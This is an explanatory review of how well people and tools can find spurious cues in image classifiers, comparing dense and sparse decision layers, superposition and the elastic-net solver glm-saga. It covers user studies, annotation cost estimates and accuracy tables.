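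TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms. Its scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not reveal the planted cue. Training-point ranking returned more training images with the cue when the test image also had it. Both methods therefore depend on the user choosing the right concept or test image. An automated version of TCAV uses image segments as concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

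### The blinded user study

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
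|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to decide against deploying the spurious network. The researchers conclude that none was effective, which is slightly too strong because SmoothGrad and TCAV apparently made people more cautious. With these two methods, the median rating fell from 4 for the normal network to 3 for the spurious one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Training-point ranking didn't have this effect, as its users gave both networks a 3.

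Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious network. The warning alone didn't help, since participants who received it without an explanation rated the spurious network higher than the normal one.

A rating does not show whether someone noticed the cue. A participant might have noticed that the network used the tag but considered this harmless, or given a low rating for an unrelated reason.

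### Can a classifier stand in for the user?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. They replaced the user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network is spurious or normal. For each cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind on images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

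Heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection of shapes and at least 0.98 on the other, depending on the cue. On the second collection, the classifier was almost perfect even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could use.

In a test with artificial explanations, the known-cue measure barely distinguished heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965, from ideal ones, which scored 1. The new classifier scored 0.51 on the noise, correctly showing that it contained no information. The known-cue measure's weakness may depend on the type of image, because Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between pairs of random images. Still, it is a reason not to read much into small differences in their table.

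The reply does not refute the user study's findings, because its experiment had no human participants and its classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the cue being tested. A developer with one network has no such labelled examples. Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that people often can't perceive the information their classifier uses, which is consistent with the blinded study's result.

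### Other studies with a hidden bias

People do not always reject a network when a heatmap plainly shows a spurious cue. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When given the backgrounds alone, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, and the heatmaps put a lot of weight on the background. They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. With three types of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal dog-breed network and 2, 2 and 3 for one with a spurious background cue. Most participants said the heatmaps of the spurious network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

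The same participants were firmer in rejecting networks with other faults, such as some wrong training labels, mainly because they saw incorrect predictions. A network that relies on a background cue may predict correctly while the cue is present.

Heatmaps did better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Participants studied a biased classifier's answers on photographs of wolves and huskies, then predicted its answers on new photographs shown without explanations. By the last of three rounds, participants who had studied only the answers were right 62.9% of the time, and those who had also seen Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 84.1% of the time. People can therefore work out a background cue for themselves. But the classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, which made it easier to notice that it wasn't relying on the animal.

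None of the six heatmap methods significantly helped people with kit foxes and red foxes, two species that a standard ResNet-50 often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If the red area is on the ears of both foxes, the viewer can't tell whether the ears' shape or colour matters. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike, though with only three classification tasks, this is suggestive at best. If their explanation is right, heatmaps should work better for background cues, since it is often enough to see that the red area is outside the object.

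A pattern that people can see clearly may also be the wrong one. The engineers who used Barlow proposed reasons for a network's errors, but nobody checked them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations from 15 computer science students. Each student looked at groups of photographs in which a network often failed to detect an object, and described when it fails, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers could test 136 of the 180 descriptions on other photographs, and counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on matching photographs than on the whole class.

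Only 70 descriptions, or 51%, were correct. The share was 73% for groups chosen by the better of two algorithms and 35% for random errors. Descriptions that matched most of the group were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the algorithms. Only a quarter of these groups received equivalent descriptions from all three students who saw them.

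Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms favour photographs that the network got wrong. If 15 out of 20 failures show snow, the viewer naturally blames the snow, but cannot tell from these photographs how many snowy ones the network got right.

### Does feature-by-feature inspection avoid these problems?

An annotator who inspects deep features one by one does not need to find a test image that contains the cue, because if one feature detects the charity's logo, the photographs shown for that feature will contain the logo. Grad-CAM does need such an image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to identify sheep by an artificial patch in the training photographs. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch on a misclassified test image, because the patch wasn't in it.

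The Salient ImageNet annotators also had an easier question. They only had to say whether the marked region was part of the object, while participants in the blinded study had to decide whether to recommend a network. The annotators didn't know which cue to expect, but they knew from the form that the background and other objects matter. So they were better prepared than the uninformed participants, though less prepared than someone who already suspects a particular cue.

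False alarms should be less common too. If the feature for the logo has a weight near zero for "otter", annotators won't see it, whereas a heatmap of the class score might still highlight the logo. This benefit applies only to the network the features come from.

Annotators still need to know the object well enough to judge what is part of it. For example, it may take a radiologist to tell whether a bright spot on an X-ray is part of the disease.

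People also need to see a repeated background as a problem. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) is the closest test of this. In it, 59 people evaluated a simulated AI that decided whether someone near railway tracks was in danger. As an explanation of each decision, they saw five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Features of the scene that the AI used stayed the same in all five images, while other features varied.

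Participants rated the AI higher when a relevant feature, such as the person's distance from the tracks, stayed the same than when it varied (60.1 against 48.5 out of 100). Varying the irrelevant background did not significantly change their ratings (55.0 when it stayed the same, 53.6 when it varied). Forty people were roughly indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same and only five preferred it to vary. This is worrying because an instruction video had told them that overly similar images raise doubts about whether the AI will recognise other situations.

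However, the participants had to combine several features of a scene into one rating, and nobody asked them directly about the background. An annotator who sees a heatmap and has to choose between "main object" and "background" would probably do better. None of these studies planted a cue in a network and asked annotators to find it by going through the deep features, so it is unclear how much better.

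### Cues that no picture shows

Showing people the right photographs does not help if they can't see the cue. Blur is a borderline case. Anyone can see a blurred background, but it looks ordinary because photographers often blur backgrounds on purpose. If a deep feature detected the blur, its heatmaps would probably cover the background, and annotators might correctly label the feature spurious without realising that it was responding to blur.

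Properties of the whole image are harder to spot, because a heatmap always highlights some part of the image. Suppose a feature responds to the overall tint of a photograph, and all 49 cells in its grid have values between 5.0 and 5.1. Rescaling stretches this small difference over the full range of colours, so some part of the photograph turns red. If that part happens to be the otter, annotators will label the feature "core".

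Singla and Feizi say their method may miss gender and race, and this could happen even if the heatmap is accurate. If a classifier recognises an occupation partly by gender, the red area may fall on the person's face. People would naturally answer "core" because the person is the main object, but the picture doesn't show what about the face matters.

Traces of the camera or the image file can be practically invisible. JPEG compression, for example, leaves slight patterns in the pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, applied six levels of compression to ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier to identify the level from a network's features. With features from an ordinary ResNet-50, the classifier was right 37.3% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

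They trace this sensitivity to correlations between compression and class. The correlation was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to compression, but the two datasets differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They defined 22 JPEG settings, assigned one at random to each ImageNet class, and recompressed all the training photographs. In each class, a chosen share of the photographs received that class's setting, and the rest received random settings.

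As this share increased, the network's features contained more information about compression. They also contained more about resizing and camera make, neither of which the researchers had linked to the classes. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same link between compression and class. A developer with only the second test set would have thought the network was improving.

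Camera settings can have a similar effect. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the correlation between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. The type of camera interfered most with recognising what was in the picture for networks trained on the subset with the strongest correlation.

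The effect in ordinary networks is fairly small. The researchers classified each test photograph by its most similar training photographs, then compared accuracy when its compression matched that of its own class with accuracy when it matched that of the other classes. The difference was 2.7 percentage points for the ordinary ResNet-50. Training with random colour changes, blur and greyscale images reduced it to 1.4 points, and adding a correction layer reduced it further to 0.3. Together, these changes lowered normal accuracy from 78.2% to 76.5%.

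An annotator would miss such a cue even if all five photographs for a feature had the same compression. A developer might find a link to compression or to a camera model by comparing the file data of photographs on which the feature is high and low. But that only works if the data still exist and the developer thinks of comparing them, so it again tests for a cue that someone already suspects.

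## Why inspection breaks down in dense decision layers

Annotators can miss even a cue that is easy to see in pictures if they don't look at the feature that detects it. This is likely with a dense decision layer, because annotators see only a few features per class while the layer uses nearly all 2,048. Hiring more annotators would help, but thousands of small weights can still together outweigh the few large ones, and a single feature can still respond to several unrelated patterns.

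### What it would cost to inspect everything

Inspecting everything means judging 2,048,000 class–feature pairs in ResNet-50's dense layer, or about 20,000 in the sparse one. The person who labelled candidates for Neuhaus and colleagues took about 45 seconds for the ten candidates of a class, or 4.5 seconds each. At that speed, the dense layer would take

2,048,000 × 4.5 s = 9,216,000 s = 2,560 hours

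which is 64 working weeks of 40 hours. The sparse layer would take 25 hours.

This estimate is optimistic because the labeller was a machine-learning researcher who saw all ten candidates for a class in a row, and so had to learn what the class looks like only once. The crowd workers for Salient ImageNet took about 45 seconds per answer, and each pair required five answers. At that rate, labelling the dense layer would take 128,000 hours and cost about $1 million at ten cents per answer, compared with 1,250 hours and $10,000 for the sparse layer.

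The total grows much faster if annotators compare classes, as in the class-pair study. If n_j classes use feature j, and annotators compare every two of them, the number of tasks is

Σ_j n_j(n_j − 1)/2

In the dense layer, n_j is 1,000 for every feature, which gives 499,500 tasks per feature and about 1.02 billion in total. In the sparse layer, n_j is about 10 on average, which gives about 88,000 tasks in total if the features are evenly shared and more if they are not. Sparsity reduces the number of class–feature pairs by a factor of 100 but the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 10,000, because comparisons grow roughly with the square of n_j.

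| Task design | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, 4.5 seconds per pair | 2,560 hours | 25 hours |
| Five crowd workers, 45 seconds each per pair | 128,000 hours | 1,250 hours |
| Every two classes that share a feature | 1.02 billion tasks | 88,000 tasks |
| Each class compared with one other per feature | 1.02 million tasks | 10,000 tasks |

At the 35 cents per task that Wong and colleagues paid, the billion comparisons would cost about $358 million. But comparing each class with one well-chosen partner might be enough to rule out irrelevant patterns. That would reduce the number of tasks per feature from 499,500 to 500, and the total cost to about $358,000.

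A minimum weight, like the 5% cut-off in the class-pair study, also saves a lot of work. If it left each feature of the dense layer with 100 classes instead of 1,000, the expert would finish in 256 hours, and the full set of comparisons would shrink from a billion to about 10 million. The choice of comparisons and the cut-off therefore affect the total far more than the annotators' speed. However, a cut-off is safe only if the small weights don't matter.

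### Why a short list of features is not enough

Most studies show annotators only the top few features for each class. Wong and colleagues compare this to the way lenders explain a credit decision by its principal reasons.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose ten features each contribute 0.5 to the score of "otter" on some photograph, and the other 2,038 contribute 0.01 each. The score is

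10 × 0.5 + 2,038 × 0.01 = 5 + 20.38 = 25.38

so the ten largest contributions make up only a fifth of it. Now suppose the ten largest contributions to "badger" are 0.6 each, and the others are 0.009. "Badger" scores 6 + 18.34 = 24.34. Someone who compared only the top ten would expect "badger" to win by 6 to 5, but the network predicts "otter".

The small contributions matter here because they all have the same sign. If each were independently −0.01 or 0.01 with equal probability, they would mostly cancel out, and their sum would typically be about 0.01 × √2,038, or 0.45, which is less than any one of the ten large contributions. Whether a short list is adequate therefore depends on the network and has to be tested.

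Wong and colleagues ran such a test. They measured the network's accuracy first with only the ten largest weights of each class by absolute value, and then with only those ten removed. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| Network | Decision layer | All features | Top ten only | The rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
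| Robust ResNet-50 | Dense | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Sparse | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Wide ResNet | Dense | 77.1 | 72.4 | 48.8 |
| Wide ResNet | Sparse | 73.5 | 73.5 | 0.9 |

Using only the top ten features lowers the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 by 15.6 percentage points with a dense layer and 2.5 points with a sparse one. The dense layer therefore needs lower-ranked features to classify at least 15.6% of the photographs correctly.

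The last column shows that the dense layer still classifies more than half of the photographs correctly without its top ten features. If a developer tried to remove a water cue by setting the weight of a water feature in the top ten to zero, the network might still recognise otters by water, because some of the other 2,038 features may also respond to it.

The comparison between the layers is a little unfair, because ten features are about half of those the standard network's sparse layer uses per class, but only half a per cent of those the dense layer uses. Even a sparse layer can depend on features outside a short list. In the robust network, the sparse layer loses 14 points when limited to its top ten.

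The robust network's dense layer does worst, and its top ten features are less accurate than the rest. This is worrying because the Salient ImageNet annotators inspected a robust ResNet-50 and saw only five features per class. However, Wang and colleagues, like Singla and Feizi before them, ranked features by weight multiplied by average value, not by weight alone. A feature with a large weight contributes little if it is rarely active, so their ranking may capture more of the network's behaviour than the test suggests.

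The wide ResNet is an exception, as its dense layer keeps 72.4 of 77.1 points with ten features per class. A short list of features can therefore represent a dense layer fairly well. Developers can check this for their own network before paying for annotation, because the test requires only the weights and a set of labelled photographs.

On a dataset with ten kinds of scene, the standard network's dense layer scored 83.3% with all features, 83.6% with only the top ten and 81.2% with only the rest. Either set alone is enough to roughly match the full layer's accuracy, so an annotator who found no background cue in the top ten would still have little reason to think that the network uses none.

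### Cues that short lists missed

Wong and colleagues also found that a short list of features can hide a known bias. Toxic-BERT, a language model that classifies online comments as toxic or harmless, treats mentions of nationalities, religions and other identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Such words made up 27% of the word clouds for toxicity-detecting features in the sparse layer, but only 7.5% in the dense layer, even when the researchers looked at the ten features with the largest weights. In the accuracy test, the dense layer lost most of its advantage over guessing when it was limited to its top five features. It scored 55.4% on a balanced set of comments, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 83.3% when it used all its features.

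There are similar omissions for images. Of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the dataset of cues photographed without their objects, 46 have no spurious feature in the Salient ImageNet labels, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues examined the robust network behind those labels and found that the bird feeder was not among its top five features for "hummingbird". The network's low score on photographs of the feeder alone shows that it still relies on the feeder.

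This shows that a network can rely on a harmful cue that its top five features don't reveal. But 46% isn't the share of all cues that five features miss, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from their own discoveries, which leaves out any cues that only the other method found.

### Weights that mislead when read alone

A feature's weight can also be hard to interpret by itself. Wong and colleagues looked at the features with the largest weights for "positive" in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The feature with the second-largest weight in the dense layer responded to negative words, whereas the sparse layer's top features all responded to positive words.

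One possible reason inspection breaks down is that training adjusts all the weights together, so one weight can compensate for another. Suppose two features both respond to water and nearly always have the same value, and their weights for "otter" are 3 and −2. Together they add about one point to the otter score for each unit of that value. Even if annotators correctly identified the pattern as water, one who saw only the first feature would think water matters three times as much as it does, and one who saw only the second would think it counts against otters.

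A program could correct this by adding up the weights of all the features that annotators describe as "water". But it would need a correct description of every one of those features, including the ones with small weights.

### One feature in many classes

Nearly two thirds of the spurious features in Salient ImageNet are core for another class, like the flower feature that is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Some sharing is unavoidable even when each class's list has only five features, because 1,000 classes then have 5,000 places to fill from 2,048 features. Each feature used must appear in at least 2.4 lists on average.

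A feature shared by several classes is not necessarily hard to understand. Once someone knows that a feature responds to flowers, they can use a class's name to decide whether the feature is core or spurious for that class, without looking at more pictures. This works as long as the feature responds to flowers in every class.

Many features probably aren't that simple. When the images for one feature look quite different from class to class, as Neuhaus and colleagues observed, the feature may respond to something abstract that the images share, or it may be polysemantic.

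### Polysemantic features and superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation for polysemantic features. In its experiments, small networks trained on artificial data had to represent more patterns than they had numbers available. When each pattern appeared only rarely, the networks packed several patterns into the same numbers, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that one pattern can partly look like another.

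A layer with only two deep features and three patterns to represent shows how this works. Suppose whiskers, snow and water produce these values:

| Pattern in the photograph | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whiskers and snow | 1 | 1 |

If a class has a weight of 1 for both features and a bias of −1, its score is 0 for whiskers, 0 for snow and 0.4 for water, so among single patterns the class responds only to water. An annotator who looked at the photographs with the highest values for each feature would see whiskers for the first and snow for the second. They would have no reason to suspect water, because the class's response to it appears only when the two features are combined.

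The last row shows the interference. A photograph with both whiskers and snow gives the class a score of 1, which is higher than the score for water. If whiskers and snow rarely appear together, this mistake adds little to the training loss, and allowing this interference lets the network represent a third pattern.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the underlying counting argument. If there are more patterns than features, not every pattern can have its own feature, so some features have to respond to more than one pattern. ImageNet's 1,000 classes involve many kinds of fur, leaves, water and metal, and a network could probably use more than 2,048 such patterns. This is an assumption, because nobody has a complete list of them.

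A feature can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that features also become polysemantic when a network has enough room for every pattern but does not line the patterns up with individual features. For example, whiskers might produce the values (0.8, 0.6) on two features, and snow (−0.6, 0.8). Both features then respond to both patterns, but the patterns do not interfere, because a weighted sum of the features can recover either one exactly. An annotator who sees one feature at a time will find these features just as confusing as those caused by superposition.

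### How many patterns does one feature mix?

Reducing the number of features would leave annotators with less to inspect, but more classes would have to share each feature. *Take 5* (2023) argues that people can follow a network's decisions only if it has few features overall as well as few per class. Its networks used five of 50 features for each class and kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of a network with 2,048 features on four datasets. If 1,000 classes each used five of 50 features, however, an average of 100 classes would share each feature.

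*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) measures the features in networks of this kind. Its networks give every class at most five features, each with the same weight. This rules out superposition in the decision layer, so any remaining mixture is within the features themselves.

To count the patterns a feature responds to, the researchers took correctly classified training photographs from the classes that use the feature. For each photograph, they measured how much of each channel in the earlier layers was active and reduced these measurements to a single value. If a feature responds to two unrelated patterns, the values should form two clusters. They fitted different numbers of bell curves to the values and chose the number of curves that fitted best after a penalty for each additional curve.

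A ResNet-50 feature contained an average of 4.93 patterns on ImageNet, 2.58 on a dataset of 200 bird species, and 2.38 on one of 196 car models. Across feature lists of different sizes, features that served more classes generally contained more patterns.

The number of bell curves can overstate the number of patterns, because a single pattern whose values are unevenly spread may need two curves. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore also trained networks on the bird and car datasets together. Many features served both, and the method separated the birds from the cars every time, without information about which dataset a class came from. This is good evidence that the clusters can be real, but separating birds from cars is much easier than separating an otter from the water around it.

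These numbers may not carry over to an ordinary dense layer. The researchers had selected a small set of features and retrained the network to use them, and sharing a feature among 100 classes makes it more likely to mix patterns. In a dense layer, each feature has weights for ten times as many classes, but many of those weights are small. Norrenbrock and colleagues also note that a person could hardly name one thing that is equally important to 100 classes. A feature might therefore look polysemantic to people even if it represents a single pattern within the network.

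In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) examined all 2,048 channels in the last block of an unmodified ResNet-50. The averages of these channels are the deep features. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and sorted them into two to five groups by CLIP similarity. A channel scored high on the polysemanticity index if its groups were well separated, matched different classes and had clearly different names.

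About 54% of the top patches for channel 1680 showed columns, and about 46% showed foliage. Channel 1721 responded consistently to dog faces. Channels in the last block scored higher than those in the previous block, and two or three groups usually described the high-scoring channels best.

The examples are useful, but the scores are weak evidence of how common polysemantic features are. The method rarely finds only one group, which is expected because it always looks for at least two. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of channels correlated only about 0.42 with the old one. One of their baselines rotated all the patches' coordinates together, which leaves the distances between patches unchanged and so can't remove any clusters.

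They also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the most activating patch in a photograph with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the channel's activation, but a patch from the channel's other group lowered it. If a channel responds to both columns and foliage, swapping one for the other should make little difference. The result may mean that the surrounding picture matters, or that the second group activates the channel less than its place among the top patches suggests.

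Seeing photographs from only one class at a time helps annotators. If a feature responds to columns in one class and foliage in another, the top photographs for each class will probably show the relevant pattern. Salient ImageNet shows annotators one class at a time, which may be why most of its labels held up on further photographs from the same class. But each label applies only to that class, so annotators have to look at the feature again for every other class.

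### Can people predict the network from its features?

Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand a dense layer less well than a sparse one. They compared the original dense layer of a robust ResNet-50 with a sparse layer that used an average of 39 features per class and reached 57.7% accuracy. Annotators saw some of the features for an unnamed class and had to guess which photograph the network would score highest for that class.

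The researchers chose 100 classes at random and made ten tasks per class for each layer, or 2,000 in total. Each task showed visualisations of five features, drawn at random from those whose weight was more than 5% of the largest. A number from 0 to 100 below each visualisation gave the feature's importance to the network.

Annotators then chose among three photographs. The researchers had ranked all the test photographs by the probability the network gave the class, and picked one from the top 0.01%, one from between the top 1% and 2%, and one from between the top 5% and 10%. The right answer was the photograph with the highest probability, even if it belonged to another class. Five annotators did each task for four cents each. The researchers kept a task if at least two annotators answered, and took a majority vote weighted by confidence.

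| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6% ± 3.1 | 63.0% ± 3.0 |
| Right answer belongs to the class | 44.0% ± 5.0 | 72.2% ± 4.7 |
| Right answer belongs to another class | 30.6% ± 3.7 | 57.3% ± 4.0 |

Guessing would give 33.3%, and with the dense layer annotators did hardly better overall. When the correct photograph showed the class itself, they scored 44.0%, which is clearly above chance, so they did learn something from the pictures. With the sparse layer, they did well even when the correct photograph showed something else. That case is more interesting for finding spurious cues, because annotators have to predict the network's behaviour instead of just recognising the object.

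Showing annotators five features favours the sparse layer. Five out of 39 is about 13% of the features that the sparse layer uses for a class, and more if some of the 39 fall below the cut-off. If 1,000 of the dense layer's features passed the cut-off, five would be 0.5%. Annotators might then understand each picture perfectly and still fail, because the other 995 features determine most of the score. The study therefore tests both whether people can understand the individual features and whether five features are enough to predict the result, at once.

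The class-pair study comes closer to answering the first question, because each of its tasks concerned a single feature. Annotators recognised a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. The difference was much larger in the prediction task, where annotators were 29.7 points above chance with the sparse layer and 2.3 points above chance with the dense one. The two studies are not strictly comparable because they used different networks and measures, but they suggest that much of the gap in the prediction task arises because five features represent so little of the dense layer.

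A fairer comparison would show annotators enough features from each layer to account for, say, half of the class score. For the dense layer, that might mean hundreds of pictures per task, which is more than anyone could take in. Wong and colleagues are therefore still right that, in practice, people understand the sparse layer better. But their result doesn't show that a typical feature of the dense layer is meaningless to people.

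With the sparse decision layer, annotators were still wrong in 37% of tasks, even though the three photographs came from widely separated parts of the network's ranking.

### Labour or intelligibility?

Labour is the first limit for a research group with a few thousand dollars. Inspecting the 5,000 pairs in Salient ImageNet cost about $2,500, and inspecting the whole dense layer would cost 400 times as much, or about $1 million. But a large company could spend that much, or 64 weeks of one expert's time, on inspecting a classifier it planned to use widely.

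Most of that work would also be unnecessary if each of the 2,048 features responded to a single pattern that people could name. Annotators would describe each feature only once, which would take about two and a half hours at 4.5 seconds per feature. They could then judge from the class names whether the pattern is core or spurious for each class, starting with the classes for which the feature has the largest weights. A program could add up the contributions of all features with the same description, so even thousands of small weights would be manageable.

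Annotators could be paid to label all two million pairs and still miss the water in the example with whiskers and snow, because water has no feature of its own. Intelligibility therefore probably limits inspection more than the number of pairs does, although the evidence from ordinary dense networks is still thin. The best count of mixed patterns comes from networks with specially selected features, and the prediction study doesn't separate features that people can't understand from features that they never saw.

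## Sparse decision layers as a remedy

The main benefit of a sparse decision layer is that inspectors have far fewer class–feature pairs to judge. To build one, Wong and colleagues keep the deep features of the training photographs fixed and fit a new decision layer to them, with a penalty that sets most of the layer's weights to exactly zero.

Pruning the original dense layer by deleting its smallest weights would also make it sparse. But the weights of a dense layer compensate for one another, so the remaining weights might no longer work well together. Refitting the layer lets them adjust, and statisticians already had methods for fitting sparse linear models with guarantees of optimality.

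### The elastic net

The method they chose is the elastic net. In its simplest form, it finds the weights that minimise

(1/2N) Σ_i (β_0 + Σ_j β_j x_ij − y_i)² + λ [α Σ_j |β_j| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ_j β_j²]

Here N is the number of photographs, x_ij is the value of feature j on photograph i, y_i is the correct answer, β_j is the new weight of feature j, and β_0 is the bias. The first term measures the error and the second is the penalty. This version predicts a single number, but for several classes, a measure of error suited to probabilities replaces the squared error and the penalty stays the same.

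Before fitting, a program rescales each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, a feature with small values would need a large weight to have any effect, and would incur a larger penalty for it.

λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α divides it between absolute values and squares. The absolute values produce the zeros. Their cost rises at the same rate however small a weight is, so a feature that reduces the error by less than this cost ends up with a weight of zero. The squares can't do this, because a tiny weight costs almost nothing when squared. They shrink the weights without removing any.

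The squares help when features duplicate each other. In the earlier example, the two water features always have the same value, so their weights of 3 and −2 together add one point to "otter" per unit of water. Weights of 1 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5, would have the same effect.

| Weights of the two features | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
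| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The absolute values rule out the first pair, which would mislead an annotator who saw only one of the features. Of the other two pairs, the squares leave the one with equal weights, so both water features stay in the layer. Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99 in their timing experiments, so the squares had only a slight influence.

### The regularisation path and the choice of one layer

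Nobody knows in advance which λ gives a useful layer, so the program fits a series of layers with different values. It starts at the smallest λ that sets every feature's weight to zero, leaving only the bias. It then lowers λ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, about 7% at a time, and starts each fit from the previous solution. This series of layers, from empty to nearly dense, is called the regularisation path.

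Wong and colleagues held back 10% of the training photographs as a validation set and picked the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within five percentage points of the best on the path. For example, if the layers with 400, 60, 20 and 8 features per class scored 80%, 78%, 76% and 71%, the rule would select the one with 20. The five-point limit is arbitrary, and they say developers can change it to suit the application.

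The path also shows the order in which features enter a class. Features that entered early seemed to Wong and colleagues to match the object better than later ones. If that holds generally, a very sparse layer may leave out some of the background cues a developer is looking for.

### How the solver works

Standard software for the elastic net is too slow for a million photographs with 2,048 features each. Wong and colleagues therefore wrote a solver, glm-saga, that runs on a graphics processor. It repeats these steps:

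1. Draw a batch of photographs, such as 512, and calculate the error a_i on each, which is the predicted value minus the correct one.
2. Multiply each error by the photograph's features to get its gradient, and average these over the batch to get g.
3. Repeat the calculation with the errors stored when these photographs last came up, which gives g′.
4. Change the weights by β ← β − γ(g − g′ + ḡ), where γ is the step size and ḡ is the average stored gradient over all photographs.
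5. Move every weight towards zero, and set the smallest to exactly zero.
6. Store the new errors and update ḡ.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce the variance of the updates. The gradient of one batch depends on which photographs are in it, so plain gradient descent keeps jumping around the solution unless the step size shrinks. With these steps, g and g′ become nearly equal as the weights settle, and they cancel out. This leaves ḡ, which covers all the photographs, so the solver can keep a constant step size.

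The thresholding in step 5 is

β_j ← sign(β_j) · max(|β_j| − γλα, 0) / (1 + γλ(1 − α))

If γλα is 0.01 and α is close to 1, a weight of 0.03 becomes about 0.02, and a weight of −0.006 becomes 0. A feature keeps a non-zero weight only if the gradient steps move that weight away from zero faster than the thresholding shrinks it.

For each photograph, the solver stores one error for each of the 1,000 classes instead of the full gradient, which would take 2,048 numbers per class. It can do this because the gradient is the error times the features, and the features are already available. For ImageNet, the errors come to about 1.3 billion numbers, which fit in the memory of one graphics processor. This shortcut requires moving the squared penalty into step 5, so the published proof of fast convergence no longer strictly applies, but the solver still converged well in practice.

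On 50,000 small photographs, the solver computed a full path in 33 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for glmnet, the standard package. With only 1,000 photographs, glmnet was faster. The path for all of ImageNet took about six hours, far less than the 1,250 hours that crowd workers would need to label the resulting sparse layer.

### What sparsity costs in accuracy

Switching to a sparse layer lowered the accuracy of the three ImageNet networks in the test of short feature lists by between 1.2 and 3.6 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on other tasks, in per cent. Places-10 is the dataset with ten kinds of scene. BERT is a language model, and Debiased-BERT is a version of the toxicity classifier that its developers trained to rely less on identity words. The comment tests are balanced, so guessing gives 50%.

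| Task | Network | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-10 | Standard ResNet-50 | 83.3 | 77.4 |
| Places-10 | Robust ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| Positive film reviews | BERT | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | Toxic-BERT | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| Insults | Toxic-BERT | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| Identity hate | Toxic-BERT | 79.9 | 74.9 |
| Toxic comments | Debiased-BERT | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| Threats | Debiased-BERT | 77.5 | 69.0 |

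The standard network lost 5.9 points of accuracy on Places-10, much more than on ImageNet. Part of this loss is due to the selection rule, which always takes the sparsest layer it allows. When the researchers removed the ten largest weights of each class, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, so the layer probably used no more than about ten features per class. A developer who wanted more accuracy could choose a denser layer from the same path.

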